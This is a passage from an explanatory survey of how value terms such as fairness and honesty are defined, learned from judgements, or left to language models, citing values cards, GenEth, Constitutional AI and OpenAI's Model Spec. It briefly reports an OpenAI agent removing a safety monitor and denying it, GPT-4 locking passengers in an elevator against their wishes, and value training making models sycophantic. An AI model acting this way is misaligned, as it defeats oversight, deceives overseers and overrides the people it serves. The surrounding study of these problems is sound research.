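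The discussions were slow and reflected the views of only three people, so the team designed a questionnaire for ten doctors and nurses. First, five professionals look through 75 real cases for conflicts between the principles, and the team uses these to create 150 realistic ones. The participants then work in two phases:

1. Each person gets 15 cases, including the diagnosis, and predicts how a medical action would change the patient's criteria.
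2. Each person gets 45 different cases with the predicted changes but no diagnosis. They say whether the action promotes, demotes or doesn't affect each principle, or that they don't know.

This gives three judgements per case, and a program would then search for the formulas that fit them best. The team and the doctors suspect that the diagnosis doesn't affect such judgements once the other criteria are known. But the study can hardly test this, because participants don't see the diagnosis.

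The 2025 paper contains the design and the variables but no finished formulas. *C2*, a list of software components from VALAWAI, the EU-funded project behind this work, now includes a calculator for each of the four principles, even justice. VALAWAI's demonstration *Patient treatment UI* gives doctors feedback on how well a treatment fits the principles. The justice calculator can produce a score whether or not the doctors who read it would agree with its definition of justice.

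### Describing what people pay attention to

Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman of the Meaning Alignment Institute use "values cards", which describe a value by what a person pays attention to when making a choice. They don't try to turn values into formulas.

In the talk *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?*, Klingefjord describes three ways of being honest. One person notices how a statement feels as they say it and whether they can fully endorse it. Another considers whether listeners might take the words to mean something stronger than intended. The third relies on rigorous methods, and their card lists doubts about the limits of those methods and the clarity that comes from separating facts from speculation. All three might give honesty the same score in a survey, but their cards would differ.

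*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) explains how people produce these cards. A language model interviews them about a difficult decision, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It asks them to reflect on how they would choose their words, for example by considering whether an answer is kind or supportive. If it only asked for an opinion, many people would reply with a slogan like "pro-life" or "pro-choice". The cards should contain only criteria that people value for their own sake.

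Participants also consider where each value applies and which values are wiser than others. When they broadly agree that one value is wiser than another in a certain context, the researchers connect the two in a network they call a moral graph. The researchers can use PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages by their links, to find the values that should guide an AI model in that context.

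On uHelp, a single parent's card for fairness might mention "whether people who ask for help also offer it", and a volunteer's might mention "whether one of us is doing much more than the others". That would be enough to show that they mean different things by fairness. But the cards wouldn't specify how much more is too much, so another person or a language model would have to decide whether a particular month fits the card. The taxonomy's tolerance does set a limit, though an arbitrary one.

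The interview could also influence the answers. Edelman and colleagues warn that in long conversations with AI, it becomes hard to tell what people would have said themselves from suggestions they simply accepted. Their warning is about other methods, but it seems to apply to values cards too. One participant in *AI and My Values* began to doubt his own survey answer after reading a model's reasoning. It would therefore be worth testing a card on a new case before its owner approves it.

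### Thick models of value

Edelman and colleagues consider values cards an early example of what they call "thick models of value", which represent values with more structure than a ranking or a sentence. They object to rankings because a ranking doesn't show whether someone puts their career before their relationships out of ambition or because of social pressure.

They also find plain text inadequate. Suppose a model is supposed to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. Giving the answers would help the student pass, but refusing would help the student learn, and the word "helpful" doesn't specify which matters more.

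They propose four ways to add structure:

1. Restrict what can count as a value, for example by excluding things like wealth that people want only as a means.
2. Require a connection to what people do, so that a rule counts as a norm only if a community accepts or practises it.
3. Check whether a value holds up from different points of view, as honesty tends to.
4. Accept a new value only if it improves on an old one. If honesty conflicts with tact, for instance, respect for the other person might explain when each should come first.

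Edelman and colleagues compare this structure to a grammar, which constrains how people form sentences but not what they say. Likewise, the structure can settle little about fairness. Both meanings on uHelp could probably pass these tests, since each community has reasons for its rule and lives by it. A thick model, unlike a score, could record those reasons, but a community of single parents and older people would still have to decide which rule to use. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is still mostly theoretical and has few implementations.

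### Keeping a definition up to date

The three doctors were willing to spend months on definitions. Osman and d'Inverno think this may be too much to ask of the users of an app like uHelp. Their taxonomy lets people rate only some of the nodes, but someone still has to come up with the concepts and properties.

The work also doesn't end once everyone agrees. Osman and d'Inverno adopt a list of five ways in which values change:

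- A new value emerges.
- A value becomes relevant or irrelevant in a certain context.
- A value becomes more or less important.
- People come to understand the concept differently.
- People find a different way to put the concept into practice.

For example, a uHelp community might replace the measure of reciprocity that locks out volunteers who never get picked. Its members would still care about reciprocity as much as before and understand it the same way, but the software would need a new property.

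Designers also cannot assume that a definition will work elsewhere. Osman and d'Inverno found that firefighters in Costa Rica had "categorically different" values from those in Catalonia. The taxonomy can accommodate all of these changes, but only after someone notices that a rule no longer fits. A button for disputing decisions on uHelp would be a simple way to find such rules.

### Can a checkable rule capture fairness?

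The word "thick" in thick models of value comes partly from philosophy, where Bernard Williams popularized the distinction between thick and thin ethical concepts. Thick concepts, such as cruelty and courage, both describe and evaluate, while thin ones, such as good and wrong, do little more than evaluate. Fairness seems to be thick, because people who call a rota fair are praising it and describing how it shares out the nights.

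Philosophers disagree about whether the two parts can be separated. R. M. Hare thought they could be. If he was right, engineers could write the descriptive part of "fair" as a set of properties, and people could decide separately how much they care about those properties.

John McDowell argued that this may be impossible. The actions we call cruel might have nothing in common that someone could recognise without understanding why people object to cruelty. An outsider could memorise every past example and still not know whether to call the next action cruel. The rule that locks out willing volunteers gives his view some support, because members who call that rule unfair can't just mean that someone has broken it.

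Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied that people learn such words from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases. There must therefore be some pattern they pick up, even if it is far too complicated to write down as three norms. A defender of McDowell could answer that people pick up the pattern because they share human concerns, which a program may lack.

Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka take a position in between. They hold that calling a distribution "just" means saying that it is good because of certain features of how it shares things out, without specifying which. If "fair" works the same way, the two uHelp communities agree about what the word means but disagree about which features make a distribution good. The property nodes then contain each community's standard of fairness rather than the full meaning of the word.

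A standard is enough for assigning tasks in uHelp. The app deals with only a few kinds of facts, such as requests, offers and completed tasks, so a simple rule could match its members' judgement most of the time. Members would also know the rule and could change it if it led to unfair results. Justice in a hospital depends on many more facts, and doctors judged that a catheter demoted justice before anyone could state a norm for it. It may therefore be easier to start from many such judgements than to ask the doctors for a rule.

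## Learning a term's meaning from examples judged against it

Most people find it easier to judge an example than to state a rule, as the doctors at the Hospital del Mar did with justice. If people judge enough examples, a program can search for a function that matches their judgments and also covers new cases, called a learned grounding function.

### Asking about one value at a time

The main data for learning a term's meaning are comparisons that use the term, such as answers to "which of these two rotas is fairer?" The program described earlier predicted every vote on the hospital ward but mixed comfort into its fairness score, giving rota C a 5 and rota A a 4. Asking the nurses just once which of the two is fairer would expose the mistake, because they would say A.

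Watching people act on one value is less informative than asking them to compare options. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues give the example of someone who always picks option *a* over *b* and *c*. Any score that ranks *a* highest fits this behaviour, so an observer can't tell whether *b* is better than *c*, which matters when *a* isn't available.

Even a complete ranking isn't enough if the system has to weigh fairness against other values. The nurses rank the rotas A, C, B for fairness. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 fit this ranking, but so do 10, 2 and 1. If A scores 1 for comfort and C scores 3, and the weights are 0.6 for fairness and 0.4 for comfort, C beats A by 2.4 to 2.2 with the first set of fairness scores, but A wins by 6.4 to 2.4 with the second.

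Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues therefore use graded comparisons, which also record how much better one option is. Each comparison is a number y between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means that the options are equally good. The Bradley–Terry rule is used to calculate y from the options' scores for the value, but here y measures how much the options differ, not the probability that someone will choose one over the other. Few people could say that one rota is "0.73 fairer" than another, so the researchers suggest asking them to rate each option on a short scale and calculating y from the ratings. Ratings of 4 and 3 would give 0.73. This calculation assumes that every step on the scale represents the same difference in fairness, which raters may not have intended.

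### First the meanings, then the weights

The method of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues needs a finished list of value terms, experts who can compare options on each value, and a record of how each person behaves. It deals with courses of action with many steps, such as a drive across a city. Each step earns one reward for each value, and the whole course's score on a value is the sum of its steps' rewards for that value. For example, a route's sustainability is the sum of the sustainability rewards for its streets. The grounding function is thus a list of reward functions, one for each value term.

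A person's value system is a set of weights, none of them negative, that combines these rewards into one overall reward for each step.

The first algorithm learns the grounding function. It handles each value separately:

1. A neural network receives the features of a step, such as a street's fuel consumption, and outputs a reward.
2. The program adds up these rewards for two courses of action and calculates p, the network's own version of y.
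3. It adjusts the network to bring p closer to the experts' y.
4. It repeats this for all the comparisons, many times over.

The training loss is the average of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], which is smallest when p equals y. If training reaches this minimum and a chain of comparisons connects all the options, the learned scores differ from the true ones only by a constant, which is harmless because it shifts every option's score equally.

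This guarantee covers only the options in the data. If the value is a weighted sum of n known features, comparisons among n + 1 well-chosen options are enough to extend the guarantee to new options. But a designer usually doesn't know whether fairness is such a sum, or which options to choose.

The second algorithm finds one person's weights by inverse reinforcement learning. It starts with a guess and works out how often someone with those weights would take each action in each situation. It compares these frequencies with the person's behaviour and changes the weights to reduce the difference. The grounding function stays fixed throughout, so the algorithm can't fit someone's behaviour by changing what "fairness" means.

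### Firefighters and drivers

The researchers tested the method in two simulations. In the first, a firefighter in a burning high-rise repeatedly chooses between evacuating people, containing the fire, attacking it aggressively, preparing equipment and finding out more about the building. The 400 possible situations differ in factors such as the intensity of the fire, the number of people inside and the firefighter's health.

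The two values are professionalism, which means following good firefighting practice, and proximity, which means saving as many lives as possible, whatever the consequences. Evacuating scores 1 for proximity whenever anyone is still inside. The professionalism score for evacuating an unfamiliar building falls from 0.8 in a small fire to 0.2 in a severe one, because the firefighter risks their own life.

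The researchers wrote these rules themselves and used them to calculate 10,000 graded comparisons, from which the program had to recover the rules. They then tested the learned grounding function on 1,000 random pairs of action sequences, under six different sets of weights. It ranked 98.7% to 99.5% of the pairs as the true function did. The second algorithm also recovered the weights of simulated firefighters almost exactly, for example estimating weights of 0.2 and 0.8 as 0.201 and 0.800.

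One of the rules looks like a mistake. The researchers say that evacuating is less professional if little is known about the building, but their formula subtracts 0.1 when the firefighter knows it well. The program would learn this rule as readily as the others. It can only be as good as the judgements it receives, so a high score in such a test doesn't mean that a firefighter would accept the result.

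In the second simulation, drivers cross part of Shanghai's road network, which has 714 road segments. Sustainability depends on fuel consumption, efficiency on travel time, and comfort on a penalty that is higher on faster roads. After 7,000 comparisons, the learned grounding function ranked all 1,000 random pairs of routes correctly under each of ten sets of weights. The task was easy, though, because the function's only inputs were fuel consumption, travel time and the comfort penalty, so training only had to match each input to its value.

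The drivers' weights were harder to learn. These are the results for one simulated driver:

| | Sustainability | Comfort | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| True weights | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Learned weights | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.45 |

Driving on slow streets also tends to use more fuel, so both sets of weights lead to the same routes, and the program could not tell them apart. The learned weights reproduced all of the driver's route choices and ranked 95% of random pairs of routes correctly, the lowest figure for any driver.

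The error could matter if routes that save fuel no longer also saved time. Suppose a new road saves four units of fuel, takes one more unit of time and is equally comfortable. This driver doesn't care about fuel, so for them the road is worse by 0.67. The learned weights rate it better by 4 × 0.15 − 0.45 = 0.15, so a navigation app using them would send the driver the slower way. A program can learn what each value means from term-specific comparisons, but to learn how much each one matters, it still needs examples of people choosing between them.

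These weight experiments also made the task easier by giving the program the exact probability of every action a simulated person might take. A real system would have to estimate these probabilities from a limited number of trips.

### Real train passengers, invented comparisons

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* applies a similar method to real people. In a Swiss survey, 388 people each made nine choices between two train connections, for a total of 3,492 choices. The values were time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort.

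However, the researchers derived the comparisons from the timetable rather than asking passengers which connection was more comfortable. A quicker connection counted as more time-efficient and a cheaper one as more cost-efficient. A connection counted as more comfortable if it had fewer changes and more frequent trains. In 28% of cases, one connection had fewer changes and the other had more frequent trains, so the researchers let the program determine which was more comfortable.

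The program reproduced every comparison the researchers had specified. A single set of weights for all passengers matched about 81% of their choices, but it put practically all the weight on comfort and none on time or cost. The researchers suggest that the program may have exploited the open cases. If so, it gave a high comfort score to whatever passengers chose, and the score partly measured preference rather than comfort.

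This could happen because the program learned meanings and weights together, although it gave priority to the meanings. The researchers chose this because several grounding functions can fit the comparisons equally well, and they wanted one that would let simple weights explain people's choices. (They went on to give different groups of passengers their own weights, and Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues later did the same for decisions with many steps.) But a program that learns both together can fill gaps in the judgements about a value with overall preferences. It would have been better to fill them by asking passengers about the 28% of open cases.

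### Learning from human ratings

In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) did ask people about each value. They used 50 short descriptions of actions, such as refusing to pay for a taxi ride or giving first prize to a girl who stole her costume design. Twenty people rated how fair each action was, from 0 to 100. Other groups of twenty rated honesty, loyalty, compassion and six other qualities, not all of which are values in the usual sense (one was how difficult the action would be).

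Another 200 people rated how similar the actions were to one another, without thinking of any particular value. Wynn and colleagues wanted to know whether a program learns values better if it groups actions as people do. Suppose the program has learned that people consider refusing to pay for a taxi unfair. If it treats stealing a coin from a shopkeeper as similar, it can predict that people will consider this unfair too. If it instead judges similarity by the length of the descriptions, it may give a harmless action a low fairness rating.

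The program learned in a bandit task, in which a learner chooses repeatedly and sees only the reward for what it chose. In each of 1,000 rounds, the program picked one of ten actions and received people's average rating of that action, plus a little random noise. It learned from 25 of the 50 actions this way, then had to choose among the other 25 without further feedback.

The researchers ran the task with similarity ratings from 20 language models, whose correlations with people's own ratings ranged from 0.06 to 0.40. The program tended to choose fairer new actions when it used a model whose ratings were closer to people's, with a correlation of 0.35. The correlation was 0.41 for honesty and 0.63 for morality in general. Only difficulty had a negative correlation, at −0.24, perhaps because what counts as difficult depends on the person.

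The researchers also ran the task with people's own similarity ratings and with similarities based only on the length of the descriptions. These are the results for the 25 new actions:

| Value | Source of similarities | Average rating of chosen actions | Choices rated below 50, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | People | 85 | 3 |
| Fairness | Length of description | 51 | 430 |
| Honesty | People | 72 | 75 |
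| Honesty | Length of description | 48 | 547 |

Description length is a very weak baseline, so the comparison between language models is better evidence that human-like similarities help. The same similarity ratings worked for most of the values, so a designer could collect them once and would then need fewer judgements about each value term.

The approach would still struggle with uHelp. Wynn and colleagues averaged the ratings, so if half the raters had given an action 90 for fairness and the other half 10, the program would have learned a score of 50 that no rater gave. The raters were also all English speakers in the United States, and every action came from a collection of examples about justice. General similarity may not help much with finer distinctions. For example, everyone could see two months on uHelp as almost the same even though a single volunteer did most of the work in one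 of them.

### GenEth, an early program that learned from cases

Researchers used programs to learn ethical principles from judged cases before neural networks became the usual tool. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a program that uses dialogue with an ethicist about dilemmas to derive a principle that people can read.

One dilemma is whether a car should take over from its driver. For each possible action, the ethicist enters how far it satisfies or violates certain duties, such as staying in lane and respecting the driver's autonomy, and then says which action is right. The program stores the differences between the right action and the wrong one. These are the first two cases:

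- The driver changes lanes to avoid an object. The car shouldn't take over, and leaving the driver in control is better for autonomy by 2.
- The driver keeps drifting out of the lane for no apparent reason. The car should take over, which is better for staying in lane by 2 but worse for autonomy by 2.

The program starts with a principle that accepts every action and tightens it until it rejects all the wrong ones. After the first case, the principle is that an action must not be clearly worse for autonomy. The second case contradicts this, so the program also counts an action as preferable if it is better for staying in lane.

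The program also detects when the ethicist's verdicts conflict. If two cases have the same numbers but the ethicist judges them differently, either one verdict is wrong or the description leaves something out. The ethicist can add a feature, such as harm to people, or use a finer scale for an existing one. A neural network would probably output something between the two verdicts, and its designer might never learn that a feature was missing.

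To test GenEth, Anderson and Anderson gave five ethicists 28 dilemmas about driving, medication, medical treatment and rescue work. Their answers matched the program's in 123 of 140 cases, or 88%. One of the five worked on the project and agreed with the program every time. The other four agreed with it in 95 of 112 cases, or 85%. The program had learned from about 60% of the dilemmas, so this was only partly a test on new cases.

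The driving principle came from six cases, and it has gaps. Suppose one action keeps the car in its lane but injures someone, and the other leaves the lane and avoids the injury. The first is preferable under the clause about lanes and the second under a clause about harm, so the principle implies that each action is preferable to the other. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that six cases don't cover everything and expect further cases to refine the principle.

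GenEth learns which action is right overall, but the ethicist supplies the scores for each duty by hand, so it doesn't learn what "autonomy" means. The same procedure could learn what "fair" means from verdicts about which action is fairer. GenEth's clauses can also express thresholds, for example that speeding is acceptable only if it may prevent serious harm. A weighted sum can't always do this, so Anderson and Anderson rejected linear weights. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues keep linear weights because they are easy to interpret.

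### Choosing the next question

GenEth includes a help function that suggests what kind of case would refine the principle further. To see why this is useful, suppose the 20 members of a uHelp group compare three past months. As before, r is how well members balance the help they request with the help they give, and e is how evenly they share the work. The scores (r, e) are (3, 2) for March, (2, 3) for April and (1, 1) for May.

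When asked which month was fairer, 17 members choose March over May and 16 choose April over May. Assume that fairness is a × r + b × e. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, the difference between two scores is the logarithm of the odds, so 17 votes to 3 means a difference of ln(17/3), or 1.73, and 16 votes to 4 means 1.39. March is ahead of May by 2 on r and 1 on e, and April by 1 on r and 2 on e. This gives two equations:

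2a + b = 1.73

a + 2b = 1.39

The solution is a = 0.69 and b = 0.35, so a balance of give and take seems to count about twice as much as an even workload. Three months were enough because there are only two features.

But this conclusion is fragile. If the votes had been 16 for March and 17 for April, the two numbers would have swapped places. A meaning of fairness in which an even workload counts twice as much therefore fits the actual answers almost as well. Here is how many of the 20 members would choose the first month under each meaning:

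| Next question | Give and take counts double | Even workload counts double |
|---|---|---|
| March or May, again | 17 | 16 |
| March or April | 12 | 8 |
| A month with (4, 0) or one with (0, 4) | 16 | 4 |

Settling the matter would take a few hundred answers to the first question, but probably only about six to the last one. The general procedure is to keep several candidate meanings that fit the answers so far, ask the question for which their predictions differ most, and drop the candidates whose predictions don't match the answers. However, the question that best separates the candidates may describe a month that never happened, such as one with perfect give and take but a very uneven workload, and people's answers about imaginary months could be less reliable.

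*Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness* (Srivastava, Heidari and Krause, 2019) used such a procedure with people. Computer scientists have proposed several mathematical definitions of fairness for algorithms, and no algorithm can satisfy all of them at once. The researchers adapted the tests to each participant's answers, so they needed only a few to find the definition that best matched that person's choices. In both scenarios they studied, the best match was demographic parity, which requires an algorithm to give favourable decisions to the same share of people in each group.

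A procedure like this can only choose among the meanings on its list. If some uHelp members think that new parents should be free to ask for help without returning it, questions about r and e will not reveal this. Members may give answers that no values of a and b can explain, and that is a good time to ask what is missing, as GenEth does.

### What a live platform would have to collect

None of these experiments learned a value term's meaning from ordinary online behaviour. The firefighters and drivers were simulated, and so were the expert judgements about them, which contained no errors or disagreements. The train passengers were real, but the judgements about comfort didn't come from them. Wynn and colleagues used real judgements from a survey. In each case, researchers chose the value terms beforehand. The simulations also described every option by a handful of features, which a chat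 or social media post doesn't come with. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues say it is still unclear how well their results would apply to real data.

A live platform could still use clicks and purchases to help estimate value weights, but to learn what a value word means, it would need judgements that mention the value. It could occasionally show users two ways of handling a request and ask which is fairer, with "equally fair" and "it depends" among the possible answers. Users who choose "it depends" should be able to explain what it depends on, so that designers can find out about missing features.

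Some judgements of this kind already exist. If a uHelp volunteer writes "it's unfair that I got this task again", they name the value and refer to a particular decision. Complaints are a biased sample, because people rarely write in to say a decision was fair. Someone may also call a decision unfair just because they dislike it. Complaints would be most useful for finding cases to ask other members about.

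With each judgement, the platform would have to save the facts of the case, such as who asked for help, who offered and who got the task. It would also have to record which of these facts the person judging could see. Such records can reveal a lot about people's lives, and Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues note that some domains would require privacy guarantees.

The platform would also have to look for cases in which features or values that usually occur together do not. Ordinary use may produce few such cases, so the platform would have to ask about invented ones. It should set aside some judgements to test the learned function, ideally including some about these unusual cases.

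The number of questions needed is probably the biggest obstacle for small communities. A website with millions of users could ask each of them a single question, but a uHelp group of 20 people would need 500 answers from every member to match the 10,000 comparisons in the firefighter simulation. The group would have to use a simpler function and well-chosen questions, or get some of the judgements elsewhere.

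## Relying on what a language model already takes the word to mean

A community too small to supply thousands of judgements could get them from a language model. The designer writes an instruction such as "choose the fairer way to assign this task" and lets the model apply it. This takes minutes and is probably the most common way of putting value terms into AI systems. It works as long as the model takes "fairer" to mean what the people who depend on the model mean by it.

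### From a written principle to a trained model

The simplest version uses the model as a judge. It receives a principle and two options and selects the option that better satisfies the principle. The result is a term-specific comparison made by a model instead of an expert.

Developers also train models on such judgements. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, describe the best-known method, Anthropic's Constitutional AI:

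1. People write a list of principles, called a constitution.
2. A model that tries to follow any instruction answers a range of requests, including harmful ones.
3. A copy of the model criticises each answer in light of one randomly chosen principle, and the original model rewrites the answer. They repeat this several times with new principles.
4. The developer trains a new model on the rewritten answers.
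5. The new model writes pairs of answers, and a model judges which answer in each pair better follows a randomly chosen principle.
6. The developer uses these judgements to train the model further by reinforcement learning.

Value terms get their operational meaning in steps 3 and 5, when a model decides what a principle implies for a particular answer, but nobody writes that meaning down. He et al. point out that under the rule "minimize harm", a model might count only physical harm, or emotional and reputational harm too, and could switch between these readings unpredictably.

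Switching between readings can produce a meaning that nobody holds. In the example of the two imaginary months on uHelp, the first month had a good balance of give and take but uneven work, and the second had even work but a poor balance. A judge that takes "fair" to mean balance prefers the first month with a probability of 0.88, and a judge that takes it to mean an even workload prefers it with a probability of 0.12. If a model uses the first reading 60% of the time and the second 40%, it will prefer the first month in about 58% of comparisons (0.6 × 0.88 + 0.4 × 0.12). A reward model fitted to these judgements would treat the two months as almost equally fair, and both communities would disagree.

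He and colleagues also had GPT-4 operate an imaginary elevator under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. The first law forbids a robot to injure people or let them come to harm. A passenger told the model that the city was in lockdown because of a deadly virus. A couple then got in and insisted on going to the lobby, and the model locked them in the elevator to keep them safe. When it was later told that some time had passed, it let them out, because holding them longer might do more harm than good. A newer model would face the same choice under the law's wording.

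### OpenAI's five values

OpenAI publishes a description of how its models should behave, called the Model Spec. On 29 October 2026, it reorganised this document around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises what the company means by them:

| Value | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness to human intent | Understanding what matters to people and helping them pursue it |
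| Harm minimisation | Respecting firm safety boundaries and considering foreseeable consequences |
| Honesty and transparency | Being truthful about what the model knows, does and is unsure of |
| Human agency | Strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves |
| Care | Considering the situation of the people affected, keeping to relevant social and professional norms, and producing dependable work |

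OpenAI made the change because models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, according to *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. This makes a model's understanding of the words more important. The definitions help, but they contain terms that also need interpreting, such as "relevant" norms.

OpenAI supplements value words with more specific rules and examples of good and bad answers. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls "be honest" a good value but "not a complete decision procedure". For instance, honesty can conflict with warmth, so the model should be polite without telling white lies that amount to flattery. If someone wants a business plan for a tobacco company, the model should write it without first demanding an ethical justification.

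OpenAI also argues that more intelligent models would still need such rules. What counts as "helpful and safe" depends on value judgements. If these words were the only rule, the model would make those judgements by itself, and people would have no way to debate which requests it should refuse. This objection would hold even if the model always chose sensibly.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compares the old and new versions and finds them similar in philosophy and practice. He notes that the five values often conflict. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

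Mowshowitz quotes a passage about an angry email. The model may point out that the user could regret sending it, but shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user will eventually want as a decision the user has already made. This makes the meaning of "human agency" more definite. But suppose the user said last week, "Never let me send an email when I'm angry", and today insists on sending one. "Human agency" supports both stopping the email, which respects last week's choice, and sending it, which respects today's. A model would learn much more about what OpenAI means by the term from an example of this kind.

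### Has the model already learned the word?

The case for the shortcut rests on pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. That text includes arguments about household chores, bank charges and court rulings, and a model that predicts them well must have learned something about when people call things unfair. It has probably encountered the word in more situations than any person has. On this view, designers don't need to collect thousands of judgements about fairness because the training data already contains them.

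But the training data contains many meanings of fairness, including both of those on uHelp. A model could learn both well and still have no information about which community is using it. Better general knowledge of the word won't supply that information, but a description of the community in the prompt might, if someone knows what to put in it.

An older debate concerned the word "right". On the Arbital page *Natural language understanding of "right" will yield normativity*, Eliezer Yudkowsky gives several reasons to doubt that a capable AI that understands ordinary language would do the right thing if someone simply asked it to.

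Yudkowsky argues that the boundary between right and wrong depends on human values, which are complicated but seem simple to people because they have them. An AI that forms concepts purely to predict the world might draw the boundary elsewhere. Examples may not correct it, because they might vary in only 17 of the 18 things that matter. An AI that searches for the most "right" action will also tend towards extreme cases, where a small error in the concept can have large effects. Defining "right" as whatever a person could be persuaded to call right would not solve this, since a capable AI might persuade people of almost anything. Yudkowsky allows that an AI with a complete predictive model of a human might learn the boundary from examples and by asking about ambiguous cases.

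Paul Christiano, one of the pioneers of training AI on human feedback, replied in the comments that these arguments seemed weak. If values are complicated, he wrote, an AI may need proportionally more data. He also rejected the idea that an AI would turn "do the right thing" into a score for every outcome and then maximise it. He argued that people have an incomplete set of tentative views about what is right, though some can be firm, such as that violating someone's autonomy is wrong, and that an AI could work with views like these. But he agreed that many people were too optimistic about this happening by default.

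Christiano's view of language has held up better. Today's models use "right" and "fair" sensibly in most conversations, although nobody gave them a formula for either word. Yudkowsky's warning about the eighteenth factor still matters when a developer uses a model's verdicts as a reward. Suppose a model judges uHelp schedules by whether volunteers do equal numbers of tasks, regardless of how far they travel. Its verdicts might be fine for schedules that people write. But a program trained to maximize that model's fairness score could give everyone four tasks and send one person across the city for all four.

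### Knowing the word and acting on it

Someone can define a word correctly and still not notice when it applies. Khamassi, Nahon and Chatila (2024), in *Strong and weak alignment of large language models with human values*, found this in the chatbots of the time. They asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot three questions about dignity, such as whether a policeman violated a man's dignity by ordering him off the sidewalk in nineteenth-century South Africa. Every chatbot gave good textbook answers to these questions.

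The researchers then described four situations that threatened a value such as dignity without mentioning it. Of the twelve results, one was a success, two were mixed, and nine were failures. Khamassi and colleagues concluded that to recognise such threats, a system must work out what people intend and what their actions will cause, as well as know how the value is defined. The tests were few and the chatbots date from 2023 and early 2024, so the failure rate can't be applied to current models. But chatbots that could define a value often failed to recognise threats to it, so asking a model for a definition is a poor test of its understanding. In the Deep Value Benchmark, too, models could match options to values they were given but had trouble inferring which value explained a person's choices.

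A model may recognise what honesty requires and still not do it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that a week before the new Spec came out, OpenAI said one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. It's unlikely that the agent did this because it misunderstood the word "honest". OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, and in March it gave several reasons, including that training can lag behind changes to the document and that a model can learn to give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons.

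A developer therefore needs to test meaning and behaviour separately. The developer can test what a model takes honesty to mean by showing it what other agents did and asking which of them were honest. Testing whether the model itself is honest requires putting it in situations where lying would be advantageous. If it labels a lie dishonest in the first test but tells the same lie in the second, a better definition of honesty won't help.

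### Training a model on one named value

*How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (Arora, Schluter and colleagues, 2026) tests whether developers can train a model to act on a chosen value without changing anything else. It covers 15 values, including fairness, honesty, empathy and, to study safety, deception.

The researchers started with four existing collections of paired answers in which a person or a model had marked the better one. They used a small language model to label each answer with the values it expressed. For the value "fairness", they kept the pairs in which only one answer had that label, and treated that answer as the better one even if the original judge had preferred the other. They then used direct preference optimisation to train eight open-weight models on these pairs, and did the same for every other value.

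This training made the models express the chosen value more often, but it also changed how often they expressed related values and sometimes contrasting ones. Training on positive values made models safer, but training on every value made them use more human-sounding language and become more validating and sycophantic. Two answers rarely differ only in the named value, so one possible explanation is that answers labelled "honest" or "fair" also tend to be warmer than the alternatives, and training rewards the warmth too.

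The labels were also doubtful in places. The researchers showed people 100 of the selected answers for each value, with three annotators per answer. They counted a label as correct if at least one of the three also chose it from a short list:

| Value | Labels that at least one annotator confirmed |
|---|---|
| Violence | 99% |
| Honesty | 84% |
| Fairness | 69% |
| Curiosity | 54% |
| Empathy | 38% |

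So none of the three annotators saw any fairness in almost a third of the "fairness" answers. Arora and colleagues attribute the low figure for empathy to people expecting it from every chatbot and marking it only when an answer shows more than usual. They may well be right, but that would mean the model and the annotators were using the word differently. A stronger model would probably label more accurately, but anyone who uses one would still be training on its understanding of fairness and should check a sample of its labels by hand.

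### Do different models read a principle the same way?

If the meaning of a principle were clear from its text, it shouldn't matter which model applies it. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, using principles that language models had recovered from preference data.

The recovery works like Constitutional AI in reverse. A model receives pairs of chatbot answers, with the winner of each pair marked, and proposes principles that could explain the choices, such as "Select the response that uses bullet points for clarity." A model then applies each principle to each pair and either picks an answer or marks the principle as not applicable. The researchers select up to 30 principles that work well together and test how well they predict unseen choices. They did this with six models and three datasets.

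A model given the whole list of principles predicted 64.5% of the new choices correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Very different lists could do about equally well. On one dataset, DeepSeek v3.1 produced principles about understanding the user's concern and about relationships, which gave 65.7% accuracy. GPT-4o-mini produced principles about inviting users to say more and giving practical advice, which gave 66.0%. Reading only one of these lists could therefore give a false impression of what people valued in the answers.

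The researchers also measured several kinds of agreement, before and after a procedure that discarded weak principles and rewrote others:

| Comparison | Original principles | Improved principles |
|---|---|---|
| A model using the whole list, and a majority vote of the principles | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Two models, on whether a principle applies | 82.8% | 80.9% |
| Two models, on which answer it favours | 72.2% | 73.0% |

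Later work cites this paper for the finding that different ways of applying the same constitution agree only 73% of the time (73.4% in the first row). This figure mostly concerns how to combine principles. Suppose a constitution has three principles, which favour the fairer, the more comfortable and the cheaper rota. If rota A is fairer but rota C is more comfortable and cheaper, a majority vote across the principles chooses C, while a model that gives fairness more weight might choose A. The two methods can choose different rotas even when "fair" means the same thing in both. In the terms used so far, this is a disagreement about value weights.

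The third row is about meaning. The figures are similar enough to confuse, and even Clifford and colleagues give 73.0% for the original principles in one place but 72.2% in their detailed results.

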